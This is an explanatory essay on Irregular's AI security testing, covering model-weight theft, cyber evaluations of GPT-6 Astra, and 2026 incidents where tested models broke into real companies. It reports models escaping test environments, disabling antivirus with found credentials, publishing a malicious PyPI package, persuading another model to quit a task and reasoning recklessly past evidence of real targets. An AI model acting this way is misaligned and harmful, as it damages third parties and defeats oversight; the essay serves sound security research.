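# Dan Lahav's Case for Outside Security Partners at Frontier AI Labs

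## Who is Dan Lahav, and what does his firm do for AI labs?

Dan Lahav is the co-founder and chief executive of Irregular, an Israeli company that tests how well AI models can hack and helps the companies that build them guard against theft and misuse. Its customers include frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models) such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Lahav and Omer Nevo, the chief technology officer, started the firm as Pattern Labs in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). Globes reports in *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that until 2025 the pair were little-known engineers whose reputation came mostly from international debating competitions. The Information adds that Lahav was obsessed as a child with Isaac Asimov's stories of robots that trick people into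 giving up control. In April 2025 he gave one of two featured cybersecurity talks at a European Commission meeting on testing AI models, according to the firm's *Pattern Labs cybersecurity talk at AI evaluations session of EU AI office* (2025). By September 2026 Irregular had 50 employees.

Irregular is an outside security partner, meaning a separate firm that a lab hires to test its models or help protect its systems. The testing examines what harm a model could do to people outside the lab, while the protection work is meant to stop attackers from stealing the model. Lahav thinks labs need such firms close at hand before they release a model.

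### Protecting the lab

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the thing most worth stealing from an AI lab, because anyone who copies them has the model. Lahav co-wrote *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, the American non-profit research organisation. He was the only one of its six authors from outside RAND.

Cost is one reason to guard a model's weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring, because the model runs on the thief's own machines.

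Lahav and his co-authors drew on interviews with 32 experts to list 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. They range from outdated software and badly configured servers to bribery, eavesdropping on equipment, and armed break-ins. Another is a vendor with access to the lab's information, which could include a security partner. The experts judged how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the best-resourced states. Eight routes looked out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for states, so a lab that plans only for criminals will probably miss them. Strength in one place also does not make up for weakness in another, so superb software security won't protect the weights if a second, poorly guarded copy exists.

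Each of the report's five security levels matches one class of attacker, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, mandatory external reviews |
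| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying weights hard, an elite external attack team, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

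External reviews are mandatory from as early as SL2, and at SL3 the lab gives a well-funded outside team access to its designs and code and lets it attack. This supports part of Lahav's position, though hiring someone to probe a lab's defences is narrower than working closely with the lab on its models.

The upper rows of the table are much less certain than the lower ones. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected labs to need help from the national security community to reach it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that Lahav did not co-write, applies the same method to the know-how behind AI systems, which is harder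 to protect than weights because a brief conversation can give it away.

One SL4 measure, protecting model weights while they are in use, became a project of its own. A lab can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but the chips need the unencrypted numbers to compute an answer, and anyone who controls the machine might read them at that point. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, is about preventing this. ("Inference" means running a trained model on a user's input.) The paper starts with three parties who would rather not trust one another: the model's owner, the user who supplies the data, and the service provider, typically a cloud company, whose hardware runs the model.

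The proposed answer is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the hardware whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. In outline it works like this:

1. The hardware measures the software loaded into the sealed area and signs a record of it, a step called attestation.
2. A key service compares that record with the approved version and permits decryption only if the two match.
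3. The software decrypts the weights and the user's input inside the sealed area, computes the answer, and encrypts it before it leaves.

AI chips are harder to protect because they are physically separate from the main processor. Either the chip needs its own sealed area, which Nvidia's H100 offers, or engineers must extend the processor's sealed area to cover the chip.

The white paper adds engineering detail to the RAND report: components, design principles and a list of ways the scheme could fail. It covers inference but not training, and an insecure backup of the weights would defeat the whole scheme. It is a design, still some way from a working service. The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says only that Anthropic is probably building a system of this kind.

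### Testing what a model can do

Irregular's other job is pre-release evaluation, which means testing what a model can do, or how it behaves, before the public can use it. Labs often run these tests with the model's safeguards (the filters and monitoring that block misuse of a released model) switched off, because leaving them on would hide what the model can do.

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm's account of the 2026 cases in which models under test reached real systems, describes a typical round of testing. Staff first write scenarios based on real attack patterns. They then build a test environment of simulated computers and networks and give the model an objective. The objective may be a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, or a long campaign with many stages. Staff do at least thousands of runs, varying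 the settings to cover different threats. They test at least two models, the one awaiting release and a baseline for comparison. A round usually takes about 48 to 72 hours.

Testers need the baseline because a success rate alone is a poor measure of how much danger a release adds. If the previous model can already break into the same targets, the new one adds less danger than you would expect from its score. Testers repeat each task because a model may fail four times and succeed on the fifth. They report both how many tasks it solved at least once and how often it succeeded on average.

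Success rates also depend on how hard the tasks are. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* sets out the firm's own method for scoring the difficulty of security challenges from 0 to 10. An evaluator who knows the solution answers set questions about four factors, each scored from 0 to 10: how hard the code is to read, how hard the vulnerability (the flaw) is to find, how hard it is to build an exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw), and how much specialist knowledge the job takes. The formula keeps the total close to the highest of the four scores, on the reasonable view that one very difficult step makes the whole challenge difficult. Challenges that score below 4 are suitable for newcomers, and those that score 9 or above are work for the best researchers.

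Irregular checked the method against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition with 2,073 registered teams. SOLVE scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in how fast the first team solved it (both on logarithmic scales). That is good for a method that doesn't require running a competition, but the sample is small and the firm picked the challenges. The firm also concedes that experts may score the same challenge differently, and that what is hard for a person may not be hard for a model.

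Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the scoring to whole operations. It keeps finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and adds reconnaissance, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning. The evaluator splits an operation into steps and scores each step on every ability except planning. With *n* abilities and scores c₁ to cₙ, the formula is:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

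Because the formula uses exponentials, the hardest ability largely determines a step's score. A step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for staying hidden scores 3.2 overall. The same formula then combines the steps, and the evaluator adds a fifth of the planning score, which adds at most two points. Irregular tried this on a ten-step imitation of APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. No step scored above 3.4, but the whole operation scored 5.4, in the medium band, including 0.84 from a planning score of 4.2.

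### The GPT-6 Astra tests

Labs publish results like these in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, risks and tests. OpenAI's 2025 cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 covered Irregular's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, describes three sets of tests that Irregular ran on Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the baseline. Irregular reported that the test environments had no access to the public internet.

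FrontierCyber is the most realistic of the three. Its targets are real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges (38%), while Sol solved 34 (15%). On CyScenarioBench, which tests long, multi-stage attacks, Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once and Sol solved 6. Their average success rates were 59% and 27%. Astra also solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges, which are short, well-defined tasks. Sol was already strong on many of them, and the two models were nearly equal at evading detection, at 52% and 51%. OpenAI also reports Irregular's estimate that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per token for both models.

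Some of the successes involved zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's own account of the tests, describes one in a widely deployed open-source database. The flaw let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another gave Astra control of a process in a common browser, but the testers had turned off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such an attack. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

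Irregular sorts FrontierCyber targets by predicted difficulty. Sol's success rate was 14% on Easy challenges, 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard, while Astra's was 63%, 30% and 39%. If the labels matched what models find difficult, both models' rates would fall at each step, and neither model's did. Part of the reason may be that SOLVE cannot score a challenge whose flaw the evaluator does not know, and some FrontierCyber challenges have such flaws. The two models can still be compared because both faced the same targets, but a claim that a model "solves Hard challenges" deserves more caution. Only the Elite label fit the results, as neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges.

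OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold in its safety framework that none of its earlier models had met, and it strengthened its cyber safeguards. A model qualifies if it can develop zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so its results alone would hardly have been enough to establish that Astra met the threshold. The more direct evidence came from OpenAI's own specialists, who watched Astra build a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, adapt it to the official release in another 12, and separately break a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular's overall assessment was milder. It said that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk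 to real-world systems".

### From partner to client

Accounts of how closely the firm works with each lab differ somewhat by source and date. In September 2025 Kovacs, in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*, quoted the firm as "working side by side" with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Irregular's announcement that month, *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, gives more modest details. OpenAI cited its evaluations, Anthropic wrote a white paper with it, and Google DeepMind researchers used its testing platform for a paper that cited the firm. A year later Nevo told Globes that "Google and OpenAI have become our clients" over the past year.

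OpenAI confirms the relationship in its own documents. The Astra card has a section on Irregular's tests, and OpenAI calls the firm "one of our external cybersecurity testing partners" in a separate statement on outside evaluations. Anthropic's name is on the white paper, which proves that it did research with Irregular but not that it had a testing contract. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had also used SOLVE to assess the cyber risks of Claude 4. The evidence for Google is second-hand. Globes reports that Google, like Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, named Irregular when it disclosed that its models had tried to hack real companies.

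Nevo's remark fits Google fairly well, since using a platform for a research paper is very different from buying a service. It fits OpenAI less well, because Irregular's tests appeared in OpenAI's cards before the year he was describing. When the firm was two years old, The Information reported that all three labs were already hiring it. Perhaps a looser arrangement became a commercial one, or perhaps Nevo only meant that the work had grown.

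The label matters because a client relationship is different from an audit. An independent auditor is an outside body with enough access to judge a lab's claims and enough freedom to publish unwelcome findings. Irregular's role has meanwhile moved further inside the labs. Nevo told Globes that the firm now also helps train the models to make them safer.

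## Why does Lahav think labs need outside security specialists?

Lahav treats closeness to the labs as Irregular's main strength. He explains why most fully in Sequoia Capital's *Securing the AI Frontier*, a podcast interview from October 2025. Sequoia led Irregular's funding, so the hosts were friendly. One of them, Dean Meyer, asked why Irregular had embedded itself in the labs instead of selling directly to ordinary companies, and Lahav answered at length. Neither host asked why a lab should hire Irregular instead of more security staff of its own, so readers have to infer his answer from his other remarks.

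Lahav starts from the idea that security follows economic activity. When most business was physical, security meant guards, and when business moved online, it came to mean protecting computers. He expects much of that business to pass within two to five years to AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with little supervision. Security would then change again, much as Netflix and a chain of DVD shops need different protection even though both supply films. He says engineers can't understand AI models from end to end as they could older software.

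The labs also have a more immediate problem, theft. Lahav described it in a February 2025 keynote in Paris with Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center (and is not Irregular's Omer Nevo). Lahav and Nevo's central claim in *The AI Security Landscape* was that "you can't be safe if you're not secure," because a thief can fairly easily remove a model's safety measures, however good they are. Lahav said people he had interviewed from the intelligence community told him that the Chinese state directly employs more than 100,000 hackers. The labs facing them are more or less startups, and their product has to be connected to the internet.

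This is a strong case for better security at the labs, but a weaker one for buying it from a private firm. Lahav said in the same talk that the best state hackers are decades ahead of the market. Irregular is part of that market, and it had 25 employees in September 2025, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. Sella Nevo's example of the gap is a way to read information from the electromagnetic radiation that computers give off. A researcher named Van Eck published it in 1985, but many states had been using it since the Second World War. A security firm hired in 1984 would probably have missed it. Labs need help from governments against attackers of that kind, as the RAND report also concluded.

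### Getting ahead of the attacks

Traditional security is somewhat reactive, with defenders responding after someone discovers an attack. Lahav thinks AI changes too fast for that. A few months before the podcast, he said, even the best models could not combine several flaws to break into a website without human help. By October some could, though not every time. Models had also become able to recognise that they were on a network and work out what they could do there.

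Some established defences may also stop working. Anomaly detection, a large part of the security business, records what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it. Nobody yet has a clear picture of normal activity for AI agents, so it is hard to say what departs from it. Agents may also keep changing how they communicate with one another, or notice the monitoring and try to get round it. Lahav expects some defences to work as they are and others to need adjusting or replacing.

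Rapid progress is a good reason to start security work early, whoever does it, but it also counts against using outside firms. A lab's own staff can study a model throughout its training, while an outside firm has to wait for access. Lahav said in Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m* (2025) that his firm was building tools to test systems "way before public release". But a testing round of two or three days is hardly long enough to develop a defence against anything new that turns up. Haste also causes mistakes. In November 2026, Lahav cited time pressure to explain why Irregular had not configured the isolation controls on some of its tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, which drew on a Bloomberg report.

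Lahav's answer to Meyer was also about timing. He said Irregular had chosen a "temporal niche" by working with the organisations that will meet a problem first. Those are the labs, because they build the most advanced models. Working beside them lets Irregular see what other companies will face six, twelve or twenty-four months later and have solutions ready. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*, the investor's announcement of the deal, likewise praised the founders' ability to "see around corners others can't".

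How useful this is to other companies depends on how long the labs stay ahead and how closely the labs' problems resemble everyone else's. Irregular's publications include an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol from June 2026 and one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, from less than three weeks later. The dates don't show how far apart the two models were, but if other developers catch up within months, a warning of 24 months is impossible. Ordinary companies also have old software, careless employees and passwords in the wrong places, and a security firm won't learn much about those by working inside a lab. Lahav would presumably reply that Irregular can imitate such companies in its simulations, which it does.

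Even if both conditions hold, the benefit goes mainly to Irregular and its future customers. Lahav has given a good reason for a security firm to want labs as clients, but his answer to Meyer leaves open why the labs should hire the firm.

### Measuring before defending

Lahav comes closest to telling labs to use outsiders when he talks about measurement. He disagreed with Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, when she said that models could now do "extreme harm" through cyberattacks. He said models could clearly do harm, for instance by helping a criminal trick an elderly person out of their savings. But by extreme harm he meant something like taking down several parts of America's critical infrastructure at once, so that whole cities lose power and hospitals stop working, and in October 2025 he thought models could not yet do that.

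He insisted on the distinction because it affects how much time there is to prepare. If extreme harm is still some way off, labs can find out which abilities are growing, and how fast, before they decide which defences to build. Defences built too early make AI less productive and slow down innovation. He therefore said that people inside the labs should first support "a large ecosystem" that can take the models and measure them, and then choose defences based on the evidence, almost as in an experimental science.

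One weakness in this plan is that measurements are of little use unless people have agreed how to respond to them. In Paris, Lahav said there was still "a huge debate" about red lines, the levels of hacking ability at which a lab should activate its defences. He also said that labs were worried about the cost of the higher security levels in the RAND report, and that nobody had properly worked out what that cost would be.

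A more serious worry is that defences may take longer to build than the warning time that measurements provide. A model can gain an ability between one test and the next, but a lab can't rebuild its data centres in that time. Lahav's partial reply is that labs should spend heavily on research now, so that affordable defences are ready before the models that require them. That helps if the research goes well. It also means building some defences before anyone has measured the threat they are for, so the order of measuring first and building second is less strict than it first sounds.

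In Paris Lahav stressed urgency and progress at "breakneck speed", but on the podcast he said "I think we still have some time" and that his team slept very easily at night. The difference is partly because he was discussing different threats. The Paris talk was mostly about people stealing models, and the hackers who might do it already exist. On the podcast he was talking about attacks that models might carry out, which depended on abilities they did not yet have.

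The call for a large ecosystem supports outside testing, since an ecosystem takes more than one lab's security team. But it supports having many testers, which could include universities and government bodies as well as companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, already runs its own evaluations. A lab could therefore follow Lahav's advice fully without embedding any particular firm.

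### Testing from the outside in

Huang asked whether researchers could detect bad behaviour by looking inside a model's neural network. Lahav said this was still a very open question and that Irregular works "from the outside in". Its staff put a model in a realistic environment, push it to its limits, and record its internal activity and everything it does to its surroundings. They use the recordings to learn what an attack looks like and to train classifiers (programs that sort activity into harmful and harmless) to detect attacks. They can also add or remove a defence and rerun the simulation to see whether it makes a difference. Lahav compared this with medicine for the human brain, where people have found effective treatments without understanding how the brain works.

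He gave three examples.

- **The double agent.** A model worked as a storage assistant on an imitation company network. An attacker who had got into the company's chat system told it to download a file at all costs. The assistant had no permission to do so, and Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software, stood in the way. It found a password that someone had left in a document, used it to gain wider access in several steps, and shut Defender down.
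- **The long break.** Two models from different developers were working together on a critical security task. After a while one of them stopped, on the grounds that it had worked enough, and persuaded the other to take a break too.
- **The email for help.** A model in a capture-the-flag exercise seemed to find the challenge too hard and tried to email the organisers for the solution. The attempt failed because it had made up the address.

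Lahav said that these were toy setups. The copy of Defender was real, but the network was not, and he did not expect many such attacks in the real world yet. He gave no success rates, so the examples are evidence that these things can happen, but not of how often. The double agent is an example of someone misusing a model, because an attacker urged it on, whereas the other two models went off course without anyone telling them to.

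In the email example, Lahav said the model had understood that it was in a capture-the-flag exercise. If a model can recognise a test, its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. More realistic tests might help, but they carry their own risks. EconoTimes reports Irregular's view that internet access can make a test more realistic but can also let a model leave the intended environment, as several did in 2026. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the AI Security Institute also found unsanctioned activity in its own evaluations.

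Lahav said the field will eventually need to go beyond simulation and solve mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. In the meantime, he thinks people can make a lot of progress by noticing that something is wrong, even if they can't fully explain it. That seems right, and the antivirus example supports it, because people can see that Defender has stopped running without understanding how neural networks work.

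But a lab can run simulations as well as an outside firm can. It may even have an advantage, because the method involves recording a model's internal activity, and an outside firm has to ask the lab for access to that.

### Who should supply the defences?

On the podcast, Lahav described defences in three places: the model itself, agents that monitor other agents, and the customer's own systems. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had predicted that companies would need a hundred security agents for every agent doing productive work, assuming that nobody can make the models themselves secure. Lahav was more hopeful about securing the models, but he agreed that companies would need many monitoring agents. Within their own systems, he advised companies to treat an AI agent as they would an employee who might go wrong, by giving it its own identity, tracking where it is working,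 and limiting what it can reach. He called this only the first step, because it does little about agents that influence one another.

TBPN Digest's *Dan Lahav on Irregular's emergence from stealth* (2025) attributes to Lahav the view that no single party can supply all three. The digest is a machine-written summary of an interview, so the wording may not be his. He did not express this view on the podcast.

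The conclusion is plausible in any case. A lab can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but it can't secure the passwords on a customer's network. This means the customer needs help from someone besides the lab, which is different from the lab itself needing outside help. The customer's help could also come from an established security company. In November 2026 EconoTimes reported that CrowdStrike, one of the largest, had launched a feature that can block access to an AI model and was still developing controls for other parts of a company's systems.

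Irregular would like that business too. In CTech's *We're aiming to build the next Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike* (2026), the founders named two companies that make their money by protecting other businesses. In its announcement, Sequoia also expected growth to come from such businesses, since most companies had barely begun to use AI. The labs matter to this plan both as early customers and as a source of knowledge. The founders told CTech in 2025 that they had revenue from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which was also a research partner. In the 2026 interview, they said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed their contract.

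### What can an outsider add?

Of the five arguments, only the one about measurement gives labs a direct reason to use outside specialists. The arguments about speed and simulation support more security work of any kind. The arguments about the labs' head start and the three places for defences mostly explain why Irregular benefits from its position.

Lahav could have made a better argument from the simulation in which one model talked another into taking a break, because the two models came from different developers. A lab can buy access to a competitor's released models but is unlikely to get access to unreleased ones. A firm that several labs trust might test unreleased models from each of them and notice when they all have the same problem. Confidentiality agreements would limit what the firm could share, but its staff would still know what to look for.

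Another possible argument is that AI security specialists are scarce, and an outside firm lets several labs share one team of them. Lahav joked in Paris that the field was so new that searching for it on Wikipedia brought up a suggestion for airport security. But scarcity is also a reason against outside firms, because labs can't employ the experts who join them.

Lahav bases his case on expertise, early access and working closely with the labs. He does not make the argument many people would expect, that someone with less at stake should test a model because a lab that wants to release it has a reason to go easy on it. He doesn't say this on the podcast, in Paris or in his 2025 remarks to CTech, where he said that the firm aimed "to understand these systems from the inside". Sella Nevo came closest to describing outside scrutiny when he said in Paris that RAND's five security levels allow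 policymakers without technical training to tell a lab how secure it ought to be, which would make a government the check on the lab.

### How his 2025 forecasts fared

Lahav's claim that models could not yet do extreme harm was reasonable in October 2025 but had become doubtful by the following autumn. The hacking abilities that earned GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's "Critical" rating in September 2026 are much closer to Lahav's blacked-out cities than to a phishing email. They still fall short of his definition of extreme harm, because getting into systems one at a time is easier than disabling many at once. The evidence therefore doesn't show that models can do extreme harm in his sense, but it makes it hard to be confident that they can't.

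The mood at Irregular also seems to have changed. In August 2026 the Israeli news site ynet published a Hebrew article by Tal Shahaf (2026), *The great nightmare of the AI era is beginning to come true*, in which Irregular explained what it was seeing in its tests. The headline included the quotation "we are approaching a dangerous point".

His distinction also leaves a wide gap between a swindled pensioner and a national blackout, and the 2026 incidents fall within it. The models showed more serious capabilities than a scam email requires, but the incidents were nothing like an infrastructure failure. A lab that planned only for the two extremes would have had no category for these incidents.

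Lahav also said that models were likely to get past an organisation's defences outside simulations "in a year or two or three" if nobody built the right protections. The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic has disclosed dates from January 2026, EconoTimes reports, three months after the podcast. This doesn't quite confirm his forecast, because he was warning about agents that turn against the company using them, as the double agent did, while the models in the 2026 incidents attacked outsiders after a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. But he was right that models would soon be a danger to real systems, and if anything he expected it to take longer than it did.

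He was less certain about training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, had already made models much better at coding and mathematics. Lahav thought it fairly likely that the same method would work for security tasks, though less cleanly, and that better coding would bring some hacking ability. Astra's large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests fits both predictions, but the scores don't show which kind of training was responsible.

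## What did the 2026 testing incidents show about outside testing?

Between January and July 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations while taking Irregular's security tests. Each model was supposed to attack a simulated company with no link to the outside world, but the test environment had a live internet connection. The incidents are the best evidence so far of how outside testing works in practice, and much of it counts against Lahav's case.

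### How the incidents came to light

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents, all in Irregular's environments. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27 and disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30.

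All three were capture-the-flag exercises, and Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and found a real company with the same name. It broke in, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where most programmers get Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic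 managed to reach two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

Irregular then told its other clients. The table lists the incidents in the order they happened, which is very different from the order the public heard about them.

| Lab | When it happened | When it became public | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January | September | Broke into third parties' systems |
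| Anthropic | From April | July 30 | Broke into three organisations in three exercises |
| Google | May | September 18 | Broke into three companies' systems |
| Meta | Early July | August 6 | Broke into a website and changed its database |
| OpenAI | Date not given | August 4 | Broke into a website and used login details it found there |

Google confirmed its case only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying her team had contacted the affected organisations. Sabin also reports that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that it reportedly retrieved no information. Google had known about the hacks since the end of July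 but felt they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

The January incident took longest to find. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent, which missed a batch of records from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records from its tests and training and found no other case as serious as these four.

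### Irregular's explanation

Irregular published its own account on August 14. It focused on the exercise with the matching name, in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Engineers had invented the company's name. They normally check that such a name doesn't belong to a real business, but this time they missed a little-known web domain. In a handful of runs, often after hundreds of steps, models targeted the real site. Irregular said that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and that all the labs' disclosures concerned one underlying issue from "a single evaluation scenario".

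Lahav made his remarks about time pressure and the missing isolation controls at Bloomberg Tech in London on November 3. He added that Irregular had fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes, which relayed Bloomberg's report.

The claim about a single scenario conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario and a matching company name played a part in only one. The open internet connection was common to all three. Irregular can fairly call that one issue, but it affected at least three scenarios. A better check on company names would not have been enough, because it would not have prevented the PyPI attack. Irregular seems to have gone further. Semafor reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the firm cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them.

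Lahav's "same day" can only mean the day Irregular learned of the error. The earliest known break-in was in January and Irregular heard about the problem in late July, so the fault went unnoticed for about six months until a client found it. The quick repair is to the firm's credit, but it did not help the organisations that models had already broken into.

Irregular's upper limit of 1 break-in per 10,000 runs is believable. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500, though some of those runs may not have been Irregular's. But at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a testing round of 5,000 runs would have about a 40% chance of including at least one break-in. The actual rate may be lower, but a firm working on that scale should still expect rare events to happen.

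It is also unclear how much of this was a simple mistake. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, and that these evaluations typically had internet access. Anthropic blames both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding" with its partner. If Irregular often ran its exercises online while labs were telling their models that they were offline, poor coordination between the companies was as much to blame as any wrong setting. That would be worse for Lahav than a technician's mistake, since working closely with the labs is supposed to be his firm's strength.

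Irregular's account also gave a misleading impression of how many labs were involved. The firm said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Irregular had told the affected labs in late July, but Google had made no public comment and would not make one for another five weeks. A week before the account came out, a spokesperson had declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular may have felt that the news was Google's to give, but anyone reading the account in August would have thought that all the affected labs were already known.

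### How the models behaved

Irregular said the incident revealed nothing "particularly notable" about the capabilities or behaviour of any model, because the real site's security was so weak that most leading models could have broken in. That argument is about capabilities and doesn't address whether a well-behaved model would have attacked the site at all.

In July Anthropic had taken a similar view, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour fits what people want from them). In September, after a longer investigation, it largely withdrew that view. It had found biased reasoning in the models, which read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

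The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package. It had repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted it from various points in the record and changed what it could see. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence on their own. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model seems to have been capable of telling that the systems were real.

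Anthropic then simulated the incident to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did similar things in about 30%. Those figures may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models did harm only after saying, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. The research model that stopped by itself may have done so by chance, since it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide their actions.

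Irregular's mistake gave the models access to real systems, but Anthropic's experiments show that what they did with that access depended partly on the model. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, therefore draws too sharp a contrast in arguing that one badly configured environment is a matter of managing suppliers, while four labs losing control of four models would be a matter of what models can do.

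Irregular therefore missed something in its own tests that it is paid to find. This is partly excusable, because Anthropic investigated later and also examined the models' internal activity.

### The critics

Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, complained of "a lot of marketing spin" in Irregular's account, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He objected that several break-ins still count as several even if they share a cause. Anthropic's disclosure supports him, and Irregular never gave a total. Woodward also pointed out that the account had no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and gave outsiders no way to check them. He thought Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of leaked customer data could mislead, because its customers are the labs and the victims were other organisations.

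Woodward also objected, less convincingly, that Irregular had offered three incompatible explanations for the matching name: a staff mistake, an obscure domain, and the possibility that someone registers a domain after the engineers have designed a test. The first two are compatible, since a careless check is most likely to miss an obscure domain. Irregular seems to have offered the third as a lesson for future tests.

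Irregular had explained that ordinary monitoring tools struggle with hacking tests because nearly everything in the logs looks like an attack. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said the firm should have solved that problem before it offered testing services. He is surely right in this case, because a monitor can detect that a supposedly offline machine is contacting the internet without having to tell permitted hacking from forbidden hacking. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made much the same point to Semafor when he called keeping models offline a matter of "basic control measures".

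Zack Korman, chief executive of the AI security company Embroidery, called Irregular's account embarrassing and "full of excuses". That is harsh, because Irregular admitted human error and listed changes it was making. Irregular also wrote on its website that it had made sure the victims were notified, although The Record wrote that the firm had not said whether it had notified them.

### Did anyone else do better?

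Lahav's best defence is that Irregular was not the only one to fail. Anthropic admits that it was also unaware of the open connection, and that either company could have found it by checking the environment beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says that a company-wide security drive in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

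OpenAI's own testing failed more alarmingly. Its models escaped a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so correct settings alone would not have contained them. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was investigating further escapes.

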